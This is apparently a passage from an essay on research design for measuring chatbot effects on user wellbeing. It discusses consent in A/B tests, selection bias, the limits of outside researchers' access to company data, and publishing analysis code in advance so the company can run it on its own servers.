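The assumptions about censoring are most believable in the A/B test, partly because users hardly notice that they are in it. That is also an ethical problem when the test concerns wellbeing. Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, particularly if the researchers are looking for harm. But asking for consent makes an A/B test more like a recruited trial. The people who agree may differ from those who don't, and questions about loneliness may change how participants behave.

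The company can reduce this problem by asking for consent before it splits people into groups. It could invite a random sample of users, tell them that the study is about wellbeing, and then randomly decide which of those who agree will be assigned a feature and which will choose for themselves. Everyone would answer the same questionnaires for the same payment, so the questionnaires and payment could no longer explain a difference between the two groups. The results would apply only to people who agree to such studies. To see how unusual these people are, the company could compare their past use with that of the people who declined.

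Outside researchers can rarely do any of this. OpenAI employees analysed the company's platform data for Phang and colleagues' study, while the MIT researchers helped design the survey and the trial. *How People Use ChatGPT* also came mainly from inside the company. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* credits the company's economic research team and one Harvard economist.

Researchers can instead ask people for their data, but not everyone agrees. About 74% of the people who answered Zhao and colleagues' follow-up survey shared their usage records. Commercial panels have their own restrictions. Iannelli's paper omits the number of people in the panel and in each analysis because those numbers are commercially sensitive. The raw data aren't available to other researchers either.

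The test doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. An outside group could write the analysis code and publish it before seeing any results. The company could then run the code on its own servers and release the test statistic, the p-value and the number of people who dropped out of each arm. Readers would still have to trust that the company had supplied the right records, unless it let an independent auditor inspect them.
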